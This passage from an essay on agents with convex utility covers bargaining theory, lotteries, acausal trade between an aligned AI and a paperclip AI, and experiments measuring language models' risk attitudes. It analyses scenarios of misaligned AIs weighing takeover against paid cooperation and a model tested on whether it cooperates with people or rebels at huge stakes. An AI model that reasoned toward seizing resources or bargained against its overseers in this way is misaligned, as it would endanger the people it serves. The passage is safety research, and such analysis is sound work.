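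Some agents that care about the whole world are also unaffected. If the sculptor's utility doubles with every unit of statues anywhere, he is equally risk-seeking however many already exist. An agent that values each brain by the square of its size is no more cautious when there are brains in other galaxies, because each brain's value is added separately. A background makes utility nearly linear only if the utility function's curvature shrinks relative to its slope as the total grows.

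### What Tarsney and Thomas prove

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove related results about theories of what makes a world good. A theory is additive if it values each life by its welfare alone, then adds up the values. Total utilitarianism is additive, but average utilitarianism isn't, because a new life's effect on the average depends on the other lives.

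Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. We could raise all of them to 2, or create a trillion new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, average utilitarianism favours the first option, which gives an average of 2 instead of about 1.5. But if the average also includes 10¹⁷ past animals with an average welfare of 0, the second option raises it about 150 times as much as the first, which is the same ratio that total utilitarianism gives.

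Tarsney and Thomas prove that, in general, average utilitarianism converges with critical-level utilitarianism as the background population grows. The latter adds up how far each life is above or below a fixed level, which here is the average welfare of the background population. They prove the same for "variable value" views, on which extra lives count for less as the population grows. They also prove that a broad class of egalitarian theories converges with additive ones if the distribution of welfare in the background population stays fixed.

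Convergence can be ordinal or cardinal. In ordinal convergence, if the additive theory ranks one outcome above another, the non-additive theory does too once the background is large enough. In cardinal convergence, the relative sizes of differences in value also converge. Ordinal convergence isn't enough for gambles. For example, total welfare and its square rank certain outcomes identically when welfare is positive, but maximising the expected square favours risk. If two theories converge cardinally, they rank two gambles the same way by expected value, provided that each gamble has finitely many outcomes, the gambles differ in expected value, and a large enough background is certain to exist.

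Not every theory becomes additive. Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism gives each person's welfare a weight that falls by a constant factor with each step up from the worst-off. With a large background, it converges instead with a theory that gives absolute priority to the worse-off.

None of these theorems is about convex utility in resources. A similar result does hold for the square of a worldwide total, because

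(W + x)² − (W + y)² = (x − y)(2W + x + y),

and when W is very large, the second factor is nearly the same for every pair of options. It doesn't hold for an exponential function of the total, whose ratios of differences never change.

How large the background population must be also depends on the stakes. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10¹⁷ beings with welfare have lived on Earth, counting only mammals since the dinosaurs died out. This is far more than the number of people alive today but could be far fewer than the number who will live in the future. They are less confident that the background population is larger than the whole possible future population. That would require many inhabited places beyond our reach.

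Someone could avoid these results by valuing only what lies in their causal future. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the ideal of making the world as a whole better, and that people who apply the rule at different times can work against each other. These are good objections to a moral theory, but they give an agent that never claimed to be impartial no reason to change its values. For example, if a king wants territory for himself, learning that there are kingdoms in other galaxies doesn't make him indifferent to risk.

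### When only one of several goals is convex

Most agents want more than one thing. Suppose a prince has r million pounds. He spends x on his household and the rest on a single palace, whose value to him grows with the square of its cost. His utility is

√x + (r − x)²/100.

The best division puts everything into the household if r is below about 19.2. Above that, he equalises the value of another pound in each use, which requires

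(r − x) × √x = 25.

This equation can have two solutions. The smaller x is the best division, and the larger is worse than any division near it. When r is large, the best x is close to 625/r².

| Resources, r | Household | Palace | Break-even probability for a certain half of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 19 | 19 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 18.1 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 39.6 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 99.94 | 0.25 |

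When the prince's fortune grows from £19 million to £20 million, he cuts his household budget by about 90 percent to pay for the palace. He wouldn't do this for a linear goal. If he instead built cottages for the poor, and valued them at (r − x)/10, he would keep the first £25 million of any fortune for his household and spend only the rest on cottages.

The last column shows that his attitude to risk changes as well. Someone who saw him choose between gambles of up to £10 million would conclude he was cautious, but with £100 million at stake, he gambles almost exactly like an agent that cares only about the palace.

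Giving the palace less weight delays the change but doesn't prevent it. If he divided its value by a million instead of a hundred, he would start building at about £8.9 billion. So whether a minor convex goal ever matters depends on how much the agent might control.

If two of an agent's goals are convex, they compete even more sharply. A prince who values both a palace and a cathedral by the square of their cost gets less value from splitting his money than from spending it all on one, just as the agent with the quadratic brain lost by dividing its matter. The LessWrong essay suggests that this makes it hard to build an agent with several convex goals, since one of them will tend to outgrow the others.

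In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill make the broader claim that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources can be expected to go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, including linear and even strictly convex ones. Such preferences can be selfish, like those of the galaxy collector or of the prince, whose palace takes nearly everything and benefits no one else.

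But the claim depends on how an agent combines its goals. If the prince enjoyed his palace only in proportion to the comfort of his household, his utility might be √x × (r − x)². He would then spend a fifth of his money on the household however rich he became, although his utility would still be convex in r. The claim also depends on whether the palace can keep improving. If it stopped improving at £50 million, a prince with £1 billion would spend the other £950 million on his household.

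A convex goal can absorb one person's resources more easily than a whole society's. A prince can move money from his household to his palace whenever he likes, but he can't do the same with his neighbours' money. For his goal to absorb most of the society's resources, the others must sell to him, lose to him or let him take what they have.

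## Can agents with convex utility share, trade or keep a bargain?

An equal split usually prevents a fight between equals, but it can fail if both sides have convex utility. Suppose two equally strong agents compete for all available resources, and each has utility r², where r is the fraction it gets. An equal split gives each a utility of 0.25, while fighting for an even chance of getting everything gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Even if the war destroys a tenth of the resources, the expected utility of fighting is about 0.41, so both would rather fight than share.

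| Outcome for each of two equal rivals | √r | r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| War that destroys a tenth | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Coin flip for everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An unequal split wouldn't help the r² agents, because each would need at least 64 percent of everything to prefer peace. A fixed split can satisfy both only if war would destroy at least 29 percent of the prize.

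Tomasik shows how sharing can work between people who want to preserve wild nature and animal welfarists who want to eliminate the suffering in it. The preservationists would mind losing insects least. If the two sides are equally strong and fight for total control, each can expect 50 percent of what it wants. If the welfarists instead remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, mostly insects, and leave the rest, each side might be guaranteed 60 percent of what it wants. An agent with utility r² has no such minor concerns to give up.

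### Replacing a fight with a lottery

The coin flip is better than war for all three kinds of agent in the table. For the r² agents it is also better than sharing, so they have a peaceful option as long as they are willing to gamble.

An agent that can take any fair bet can get the value on the concave envelope of its utility curve, which has the shape of a string pulled tight over the curve, instead of the value on the curve itself. If utility is r², where r is the agent's share of all resources, the envelope is the straight line from 0 to 1, so half of everything is worth 0.5 instead of 0.25 to an agent that can stake it on a coin flip. *A Framework of State-dependent Utility Optimization with General Benchmarks* (2021) includes a proof that the envelope is straight wherever it lies above the curve. *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* uses the envelope to turn the optimization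 problem of an investor with partly convex utility into an ordinary concave one.

Two r² agents can therefore bargain over chances of winning everything the way risk-neutral agents bargain over money. An extra 10 percentage points is worth the same to an agent whether its chance was 10 percent or 80 percent before.

But an agent can reach its concave envelope only if someone will take the other side of its bets. Suppose two rivals each hold half of the resources they are competing for, and each needs 0.6 of the total to achieve its goal. A rich outsider could offer either of them a fair bet with a five in six chance of reaching 0.6, so the envelope at one half is about 0.83. If the rivals can bet only with each other, at most one of them can reach 0.6, and the best equal deal gives each a 50 percent chance. The envelope also requires a limit on resources. If r could grow without limit, r²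 would have no concave envelope, because it would eventually rise above any straight line.

### Fearon's bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when they could settle beforehand and save the costs. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. War is worth $30 on average to each state, so both would do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

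More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and that war costs the two states c_A and c_B, measured on a scale where having everything is worth 1. If both are risk-neutral, they prefer peace whenever A's share is between

p − c_A and p + c_B.

Fearon's bargaining range is the set of settlements that both states prefer to war, and it exists whenever war destroys lives or resources. The argument assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that the states can divide the stakes finely, and that neither state seeks risk. Fearon defends the last assumption by comparing a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler, who would accept a series of bets even if he could expect them to destroy the state. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, though Hitler may have been.

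If both sides have utility r², the range can disappear. Suppose that war costs each side a fifth of the value of having the whole $100. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3, to each. Each side would demand at least √0.3 of the money, or about $55, so no split satisfies both. When war costs each side the same amount c, a peaceful split exists only if

c ≥ p(1 − p).

At this limit, each side's share equals its chance of victory. If state A would win with probability p, the share p is worth p² to A and war is worth p − c, where c is A's cost of fighting, so A accepts if c is at least p − p². At even odds, a split can prevent war only if fighting would cost each side at least a quarter of the value of total victory. If one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, 9 percent is enough. Convex utility therefore makes peaceful splits hardest to reach when the two sides are equally strong.

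Fearon also considers stakes that the parties can't divide, such as a throne. A dispute over who would become king of Spain led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. In principle, the states could have let the candidates take turns, paid one side to withdraw or drawn lots. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars. Fearon concludes that when states fail to find such compromises, the cause is usually something like domestic politics rather than the nature of the stakes. Tomasik notes, however, that offering people money to give up a sacred value can make them less willing to compromise, although they may trade one sacred value for another.

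Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that neither indivisible stakes nor a taste for risk explains war, because war is itself a lottery that destroys some of what is at stake. Suppose A would win an indivisible territory worth 1 with probability p, and fighting would destroy a fraction d of its value. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A, while a peaceful lottery with the same odds is worth p. Both sides do better with the peaceful lottery, even if they seek risk. Powell compares it to binding arbitration, which both parties to a contract dispute prefer to a costly trial if it gives them about the same chances of winning, but which is useless if the loser can ignore the decision.

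A lottery also doesn't solve the problem of private information, which is one of Fearon's two main explanations for war. States may disagree about who would win because each knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and each has reasons to bluff. Suppose both sides think they have an 80 percent chance of victory, and war lowers each side's utility by 0.2. Each then demands at least a 60 percent chance of winning the lottery, but their chances can't add up to more than 100 percent.

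Fearon's other main explanation is that states can't always commit to a deal. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise. In Powell's version of this model, the declining state attacks if it cares enough about the future and its chance of victory is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If d is a fifth, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

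Different convex goals interfere with different parts of Fearon's argument.

| What both rivals want | Why a fixed split fails | What might work |
|---|---|---|
| Value that grows with the square of resources | Both seek risk | A lottery for everything |
| More than half of the same resource | Only one can have enough | A lottery, or taking turns |
| To be ahead of the other | Only one can be ahead | A lottery for a narrow majority |
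| To be the only power | Only one can succeed, and the loser must disarm | A lottery, if the loser will give up its power |
| Safety from each other | Neither can promise not to attack | Inspection or better defences |

In the last row, the rivals might value resources linearly and have no preference for gambling, so a lottery wouldn't address their reason for fighting. Agents with all-or-nothing goals can also share in some cases, such as when two agents each need only 0.4 of all resources.

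### Efficient gambling in a group

Lauzier, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes*, work out how larger groups of risk-seeking agents would divide a total. Their main result, the counter-monotonic improvement theorem, applies to any division in which no agent gets a negative amount. It shows that some winner-takes-all lottery gives each agent the same average amount with at least as much risk, so risk-seeking agents like the lottery at least as much as the original division. "Counter-monotonic" means that when one agent does well, the others do badly.

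Suppose three heirs inherit 50, 30 and 20 acres of an estate. They can put a ticket in a hat for each acre, draw one, and give the whole estate to the ticket's owner. The lottery doesn't change the number of acres each heir gets on average. But if each heir's utility is the square of their share of the estate, it raises their expected utilities from 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The heir with the smallest share has the largest proportional gain, a fivefold increase.

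Lauzier and colleagues prove that when every agent strictly seeks risk, only winner-takes-all arrangements are Pareto-efficient. If the total is fixed, every winner-takes-all lottery is efficient, even one that gives a single agent a 99% chance of winning. Efficiency therefore doesn't determine which odds are fair. If all agents in a market have the same convex utility function, they can reach an equilibrium in which each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the group's total purchasing power.

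These results require a random device, such as dice, and a limit on losses. Without a limit, the heirs could keep borrowing to gamble and would never reach a best arrangement. If they were dividing a debt instead of an estate, and nobody could make a profit, they would choose one person at random to pay all of it. Lauzier and colleagues compare this to friends who randomly choose one person to stay sober and drive everyone home.

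When a group contains both cautious agents and risk-seekers, the cautious agents' shares rise and fall together in an efficient arrangement, while the risk-seekers gamble among themselves. *Optimal allocations with distortion risk measures and mixed risk attitudes* (2025) credits an earlier version of this idea to Araujo and colleagues, who also proved in 2017 that such groups can have efficient arrangements that leave nobody worse off.

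Cautious and risk-seeking agents can also trade with each other if the total is uncertain. In an example from Lauzier and colleagues, the group will have either 0.5 or 1.5 units to divide, with equal probability. The cautious agents take everything if the total is small, and the risk-seekers hold a winner-takes-all lottery for everything if it is large. A claim to one unit when the total is large costs 25 to 29 percent more than a claim to one unit when it is small. If everyone were cautious, the claim that pays out when the total is small would cost more.

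### The pact between Amicus and Vespasian

Two friends in a story from *All About Concave and Convex Agents* make a similar trade. Amicus has utility √r and Vespasian has utility r², where r is the amount of gold each ends up with. Both will receive 10 gold or both will receive 40, with equal probability. They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus 5 gold if they receive 10 each, and that Amicus will give Vespasian 5 if they receive 40 each.

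| | Gold if poor | Gold if rich | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amicus without the pact | 10 | 40 | 4.74 |
| Amicus with the pact | 15 | 35 | 4.89 |
| Vespasian without the pact | 10 | 40 | 850 |
| Vespasian with the pact | 5 | 45 | 1,025 |

(The essay gives 4.47 for the first figure, apparently by mistake.) Each man still gets 25 gold on average, but both are better off because Amicus gets more gold when he needs it most and Vespasian gets more when he is rich. Another coin is worth about four times as much to Vespasian when he has 40 as when he has 10.

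They could trade even more. Vespasian would give up all 10 of his gold in the poor case for as little as 1.2 extra gold in the rich case, and Amicus would pay him as much as 14.9. Any payment between these amounts makes both better off.

Vespasian could also pay Amicus to bet with him, even if they had no existing uncertainty to trade. Suppose each is certain to have 25 gold. A coin flip for one gold is worth about 0.02 gold to Vespasian, and Amicus would accept the risk for about 0.01 gold. If Vespasian pays him 0.015 gold to take the bet, both gain. Convex utility makes fixed shares unattractive to an agent, but it lets the agent gain by trading with people who have different attitudes to risk.

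### Cooperation across possible worlds

Some writers think agents could make such trades without ever meeting. The LessWrong essay *Even if we lose, we win* describes a case where people have a 10 percent chance of creating an AI that shares their values and a 90 percent chance of creating one that wants only paperclips. If both AIs have concave utility, each would like insurance against the worlds where the other exists instead. The paperclip AI could devote a tenth of its world to human values because it predicts that the aligned AI would devote nine tenths of its world to paperclips. This is called acausal cooperation because neither AI can affect the other, and each relies on predicting how the other reasons.

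The essay argues that a paperclip AI with convex utility would refuse to trade a 90% chance of all the resources for a guaranteed nine tenths of them. Convex utility makes an agent prefer more risk for the same average amount of resources, and the AI already has the riskiest possible distribution, with everything in some worlds and nothing in the rest. If its utility is r², where r is its share of the resources, its expected utility is 0.9 without the deal and 0.81 with it.

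*All About Concave and Convex Agents* replies that this assumes the AI cares only about resources in its own world. Suppose that ten equally large worlds all exist, with the paperclip AI controlling nine and an aligned AI controlling the tenth, and that the paperclip AI values the square of the total number of paperclips in all ten. It is certain to have nine worlds' worth of resources, so trading doesn't require it to give up a gamble. If it trades a tenth of each of its nine worlds for 91 percent of the tenth world, its total rises from 9 to 9.01 worlds' worth. Human values would then get a tenth of each of the nine worlds and 9 percent of the tenth, for a total of 0.99 instead of 1. An aligned AI with concave utility in each world would gladly accept that small loss to secure a share of every world.

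Agents could also gain from differences between worlds. *Universes can specialize* suggests that even agents with linear utility could benefit if each universe produced whatever it was best at producing. A comment on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* proposes that a convex agent could take a larger share of big universes in return for giving up its share of small ones.

This last trade could work even for a convex AI that cares only about its own world. Suppose that possible worlds are equally likely and contain either 10 or 40 units of resources. An AI with utility r² would give up control of as many as 15 small worlds for one more large one. People with utility √r would give up a large world for three small ones. If the AI trades three small worlds for one of the people's large ones, both sides gain, much as Amicus and Vespasian did. The claim that convex agents would never cooperate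 across worlds therefore depends on the worlds being the same size, as well as on what the agent's utility covers.

It is much less certain that acausal trade is possible at all. Both AIs would need to predict each other well and use a decision theory that lets them act on those predictions. *Even if we lose, we win* gives its own argument only about 50 percent credence. One commenter worries that agents with better decision theories would exploit the others, for example by committing first to unfair terms. The paperclip AI might also conclude that people never had a realistic chance of building an aligned AI, and then it would have almost nothing to trade for.

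### Why would the loser pay?

A peaceful lottery can replace a war only if the loser accepts the result. Suppose the two equal rivals with utility r² have flipped their coin. The loser gets nothing if it hands over its half of the prize. Fighting still gives it an even chance of winning nine tenths of the whole prize, for an expected utility of about 0.41, so it fights. If both agents can foresee this, the coin flip is worth no more to them than the war.

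The lottery needs an enforcer because it leaves the loser with much less than it could expect to win by force. Risk-neutral agents who split everything equally don't need one as long as they remain equally strong, because half of everything is worth 0.5 to each of them and war is worth 0.45.

Many small bets wouldn't solve the problem. People often keep their promises to protect future cooperation, but the loser of the final bet is about to lose everything, so it has no future deals to protect and no reason to hand over the last of its resources. The winner may not find those resources worth a war. If nobody will honour the final bet, the loser of the bet before it has less reason to pay, since it will have no chance to win its losses back, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier bet. Fearon makes a related point about two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight. The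 threat of retaliation can't deter an ambush, because a successful ambush leaves nobody to retaliate.

The rivals could hand their resources to a third party before the draw. But a third party strong enough to enforce the result might also be able to keep everything. AIs might be able to make binding promises by inspecting each other's code, if each can verify that the code it sees is the code that will run. In the story, Amicus and Vespasian rely on honour, and neither has ever broken a vow.

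The same obstacle makes it hard to deter a convex agent, such as the exponential agent that attacks the last human's house despite the human's threat to destroy everything. A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests offering the agent a lottery with slightly better odds than an attack. If it wins, it gets the house, and if it loses, it gives back the world and shuts down. The agent should prefer this to attacking. But another commenter points out that it would have no reason to shut down after losing unless it had some way to bind itself. Without a binding deal, the human would do better to make an attack less likely to succeed than to threaten more damage if it fails.

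Paying AIs to cooperate raises similar problems. The modest payments that Forethought proposes are meant for risk-averse AIs. Suppose instead an AI has utility r² and a 10 percent chance of taking over. To give up that chance, it would want about 32 percent of all resources for certain, but it would also accept an 11 percent chance of getting everything. People would give up far fewer resources on average with the lottery, but they would have an 11 percent chance of losing everything. If they could get 99 percent of what they value from the remaining 68 percent of resources, they would do better to give the AI the fixed share.

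A lottery would also require one side to trust the other. If the AI keeps its ability to take over until after the draw, people must trust it to accept a loss. If it gives up that ability beforehand, it must trust people to hand over everything if it wins. An AI that thinks there is a 50 percent chance they would do so needs a lottery with more than a 20 percent chance of winning. If it thinks the chance is 10 percent or less, no lottery is good enough.

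## Do people, animals and AI systems act as if resources had increasing returns?

Researchers have to infer from an agent's choices whether it would prefer a lottery to a fixed share, and one choice can have several causes. Suppose a woman pays $2 for a one in a million chance of $1 million, which is worth $1 on average. Her utility may be convex, or she may treat one in a million as if it were one in a hundred thousand. She may also be trying to win back an earlier loss, or she may enjoy the draw. Carelessness can look like a taste for risk too, because someone who answers at random will accept a gamble half the time, even one so poor that only a strongly risk-seeking person would want it.

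A clean test would use real payoffs and stated probabilities. It would hold fixed the subject's wealth, what other people can see of the results, and whether the experimenter describes the outcomes as gains or losses, and it would vary only the amounts. In 1996 Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published a method that also removes the effect of distorted probabilities. Take a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and $50 on tails, and ask a person how much heads would have to pay to make up for getting only $10 on tails. Call the answer x₁. Then put x₁ in place of the $100 and ask again, which gives x₂. If the person gives heads a weight w, which need not be one half, then

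w × [u(x₁) − u(100)] = (1 − w) × [u(50) − u(10)] = w × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

The step from $100 to x₁ is therefore worth as much to the person as the step from x₁ to x₂, whatever w is. If w is one half, someone with linear utility gives $140 for x₁ and $180 for x₂, while someone who values the square of the money gives about $111 and $122. Shrinking steps indicate convex utility. Because both options are coin flips, a liking for gambling mostly cancels out too. But the method can't rule out the influence of reference points, and it doesn't explain why a utility curve bends.

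### People who are behind

Studies of competition outside the laboratory meet few of these conditions. In *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks compared 334 growth-oriented mutual funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds doing badly by the middle of the year tended to raise their volatility later in the year by more than funds doing well. Investors send most of their new money to the year's best performers, so a manager who is behind has much to gain if a risky bet succeeds and little to lose if it fails.

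The finding has not held up well. Jeffrey Busse repeated the comparison in 2001 with daily returns instead of monthly ones, and the effect disappeared. He traced the original result to patterns in daily returns that bias estimates of volatility from monthly data. In 2009, Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele found that managers who were behind took more risk when their jobs were fairly safe, and less when a bad year was likely to get them fired. A convex utility function for money would not change with the job market, so pay and job security are a better explanation.

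Weightlifting offers a better measure of risk because athletes must announce each weight before they attempt it, which shows how much risk they meant to take whether or not the lift succeeds. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero used these announcements in a 2012 study of professional competitions. Hopkins cites the study as evidence that competitors who are behind take more risk, but the extra risk-taking was greatest just behind the leaders and declined further down the field. This pattern fits his model poorly, because the model predicts that the lowest-ranked competitors gamble most. It fits a threshold better, since only three athletes win medals and an extra kilogram matters most to someone just short of a medal.

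Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of prizes for rank from the effect of caring about rank itself. In *Rank matters* (2014), Oege Dijk, Martin Holmén and Michael Kirchler had people choose portfolios while they could see how they ranked. Those who were behind favoured assets with a small chance of a large gain, and those who were ahead favoured assets with a small chance of a large loss. An agent with utility r² would not show this pattern, because it cares only about a gamble's average and variance. Someone trying to overtake a rival or stay ahead of one also cares whether the gamble is lopsided upward or downward.

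In a larger follow-up published in 2018, Kirchler, Florian Lindner and Utz Weitzel studied 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were behind took more risk even when their rank had no effect on their pay. Students did so only when their pay depended on rank. Some people therefore seem to care about rank for its own sake, and those who choose or stay in competitive jobs may care about it more than others.

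In an experiment that Marcel Fafchamps, Bereket Kebede and Daniel Zizzo published in 2015, people's earlier winnings in the game affected how much risk they took, but their wealth outside it had no detectable effect. There was also some evidence that people gambled to keep up with winners. The economists concluded that how much risk people take depends on a reference point that moves with other people's success. A fixed utility curve over total wealth would not produce this pattern.

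The broadest evidence is a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries by Armin Falk and colleagues, which Hopkins describes. Participants made five choices between the same lottery and different sure payments, and also rated their own willingness to take risks. Willingness was higher in more unequal countries, but this is not evidence that anyone there has convex utility, because people can be more willing to take risks and still be risk-averse. For example, someone who would accept as little as $80 for a lottery worth $100 on average is less cautious than someone who would accept as little as $60, but both are risk-averse.

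### Hungry animals

Biologists have a simple theory of when an animal should gamble with food. Suppose a small bird must collect R seeds by dusk to survive a winter night, and expects to collect μ on average with a standard deviation of σ. If its total is roughly normally distributed, it survives with probability

Φ((μ − R)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the bird needs 100 seeds and expects 90, a standard deviation of 5 gives it a 2 percent chance of surviving, and a standard deviation of 20 gives it a 31 percent chance. If it expects 110, the same increase in variability cuts its chance from 98 percent to 69 percent. A hungry bird should look for variable food and a well-fed one should avoid it. This "energy budget rule" describes an all-or-nothing goal with an uncertain threshold, so the value of food is convex below the requirement and concave above it.

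Thomas Caraco and colleagues seemed to confirm the rule in 1980 with yellow-eyed juncos, which are small sparrows. The birds chose between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. They tended to prefer the fixed number when they were feeding fast enough to meet their needs, and the variable number when they were not.

Later reviews were much less favourable. In 1996, Alejandro Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson found that animals usually avoid variable amounts of food or are indifferent to them, and that hunger changes this preference far less reliably than the theory predicts. Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed the evidence again in 2013 and still found little support for the rule.

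Animals consistently seek risk in how long they wait for food, preferring a variable delay to a fixed one with the same average. If the value of a meal is inversely proportional to the wait, a fixed 10-second delay gives it a value of 0.10, while an even chance of 2 or 18 seconds gives an average value of 0.28. Value is then convex in waiting time, but not necessarily in the amount of food.

One of the clearest results in favour of the theory comes from pea plants. In 2016, Efrat Dener, Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh divided each plant's roots between two pots, one with a steady supply of nutrients and one with a variable supply that had the same average. The plants grew more root in the variable pot when the average was low and more in the steady pot when it was high, so they sought risk only when nutrients were scarce. Pea plants don't enjoy gambling or misjudge odds, so natural selection can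 produce risk-seeking without the psychology that complicates experiments on people.

### What winner-take-all contests select for

In 1999, Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer used an evolutionary model to study contests with a single winner, and found that these breed risk-takers only in a more restricted sense than many people had assumed. In species where one male in a group fathers all the young, for example, a male that plays safe and comes second leaves no descendants. When groups are large, selection favours the gamble with the best chance of an extremely high result. This need not be the riskier gamble in the economist's sense of having more spread around the same average.

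A small example shows why group size matters. Suppose a cautious male always reaches a strength of 10, while a gambler has a 10 percent chance of 19 and otherwise reaches 9. Both average 10. In a contest between two, the gambler beats the cautious male only one time in ten. In a group of more than ten, a lone gambler among cautious males still has a 10 percent chance of winning, which is more than an equal share. But gamblers drive out cautious males only in groups of 35 or more. In smaller groups, a lone cautious male among gamblers wins more than an equal share, because it wins whenever every gambler is unlucky.

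A male with a 90 percent chance of reaching 11 and a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 has the same average and variance as one who takes the long shot, but he beats a cautious rival nine times in ten. His gamble works better in contests between two, while the long shot works better in contests among many. So even where winner-take-all competition rewards gambling, it doesn't reward the general preference for variance that utility r² would produce.

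The incentive to gamble depends on the prizes as well as the number of rivals. Hopkins discusses a 1996 model by Robson in which men care about relative wealth because a rich man can attract several partners, which gives them a reason to gamble. Strict monogamy would narrow the range of prizes and weaken that incentive. A comment on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests that in species where males can have many mates, males tend to seek more risk than females, though probably not enough to make their utility convex.

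### What language models choose

Experimenters can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, using any sums they like, without the model having any memory of earlier answers. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models choices between a sure number of tokens (an invented currency) and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. They estimated the sure number that each model valued as much as the gamble. For a risk-neutral model, this estimate is about 9.5 rather than 10, because the sure amounts were whole numbers.

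The estimates ranged from 7.8 to 10.4 tokens, depending on the model and on whether it was choosing for itself, for another AI or for a person. An agent with utility √r would accept 5 tokens in place of the gamble, and an agent with utility r² would want 14.1. The most risk-seeking result, 10.4, came from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick choosing for itself, and is still far below 14.1. The lowest came from Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 7.8 when choosing for a person and 9.6 when choosing for itself. Tying the tokens to a consequence, such as extra computing power or money, produced 20 statistically reliable changes, 18 of them toward caution.

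Mikaelson and colleagues also varied the stakes from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble was equally likely to pay half or one and a half times its average payout. The table shows what share of that average each model would give up to receive a certain amount instead, and gives the same figure for three utility functions for comparison. The calculations for these functions assume the agent has no other money.

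| Model or utility function | Given up when the average is $10 | Given up when the average is $10 million | Sure sum worth an even chance of $5 million or $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | about 5% | about 15% | $8.5 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | about 8% | $9.2 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta), Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero | $9.6 to $10.4 million |
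| Logarithm of r | 13% | 13% | $8.7 million |
| √r | 7% | 7% | $9.3 million |
| r² | −12% | −12% | $11.2 million |

None of the models comes close to the bottom row, and the four more capable ones grow more cautious as the sums rise. People do the same when they play for real money. Mikaelson and colleagues could not tell whether the models learned this pattern from human writing or from safety training.

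These results provide little evidence about convexity near total control. The largest prize was $15 million and every gamble had even odds, so the tests could not show whether the models would accept a small chance of a very large gain. The money was also hypothetical. As Mikaelson and colleagues point out, a model that turns down a gamble may be risk-averse or may just place little value on more money.

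Near-neutral answers may not reflect a model's goals, because a model that has learned to treat such questions as arithmetic would look resource-linear whatever its goals were. On a similar token gamble, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 7.6 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff and pick the larger number. Consistent with this, the older models were closer to neutral when the prompt asked them to reason first or showed them all the options together. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports a similar divide among 20 models. Reasoning models came close to maximising the expected payoff however the question was framed, while the order and wording of the options influenced conversational models. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key cause of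 the difference.

Models that can't reason before answering appear more cautious. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments by answering with a single letter. One option might offer an expected return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the difference between the scores for "A" and "B" determines the odds of each answer. At the usual setting, a model picks the higher-scoring letter 88 percent of the time if the difference is 2. Buchanan and Foster could read these scores in open models, so they could measure the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

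All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees. But the strength of their preferences wasn't stable. Changing an option's place in the list could change its score, and so could adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues that some models do have their own stable risk attitudes. But it measures how their decisions respond to perceived danger, which need not match a utility curve over resources.

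Mikaelson and colleagues found that models were most consistently cautious in realistic scenarios with a threshold. When a bad result would close a bridge or get a bank seized, some models refused the gamble almost regardless of how the question was worded. An agent with an all-or-nothing goal behaves this way once it has what it needs. The scenarios did not test what the same models would do if the bridge were already closed and only a gamble with a low chance of success could reopen it.

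### Training a model to avoid risk

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that safety training to make them harmless, helpful and honest also made them more risk-averse. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8 percent fall in its appetite for risk. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to match preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices came close to the targets.

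Forethought's plan to buy the cooperation of misaligned AIs with small payments depends on whether caution learned from small bets carries over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles. They then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, where a safe option stood for cooperating with people and a risky one for rebelling. Before training, the model cooperated about 2 percent of the time.

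| Training method | Cooperation at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
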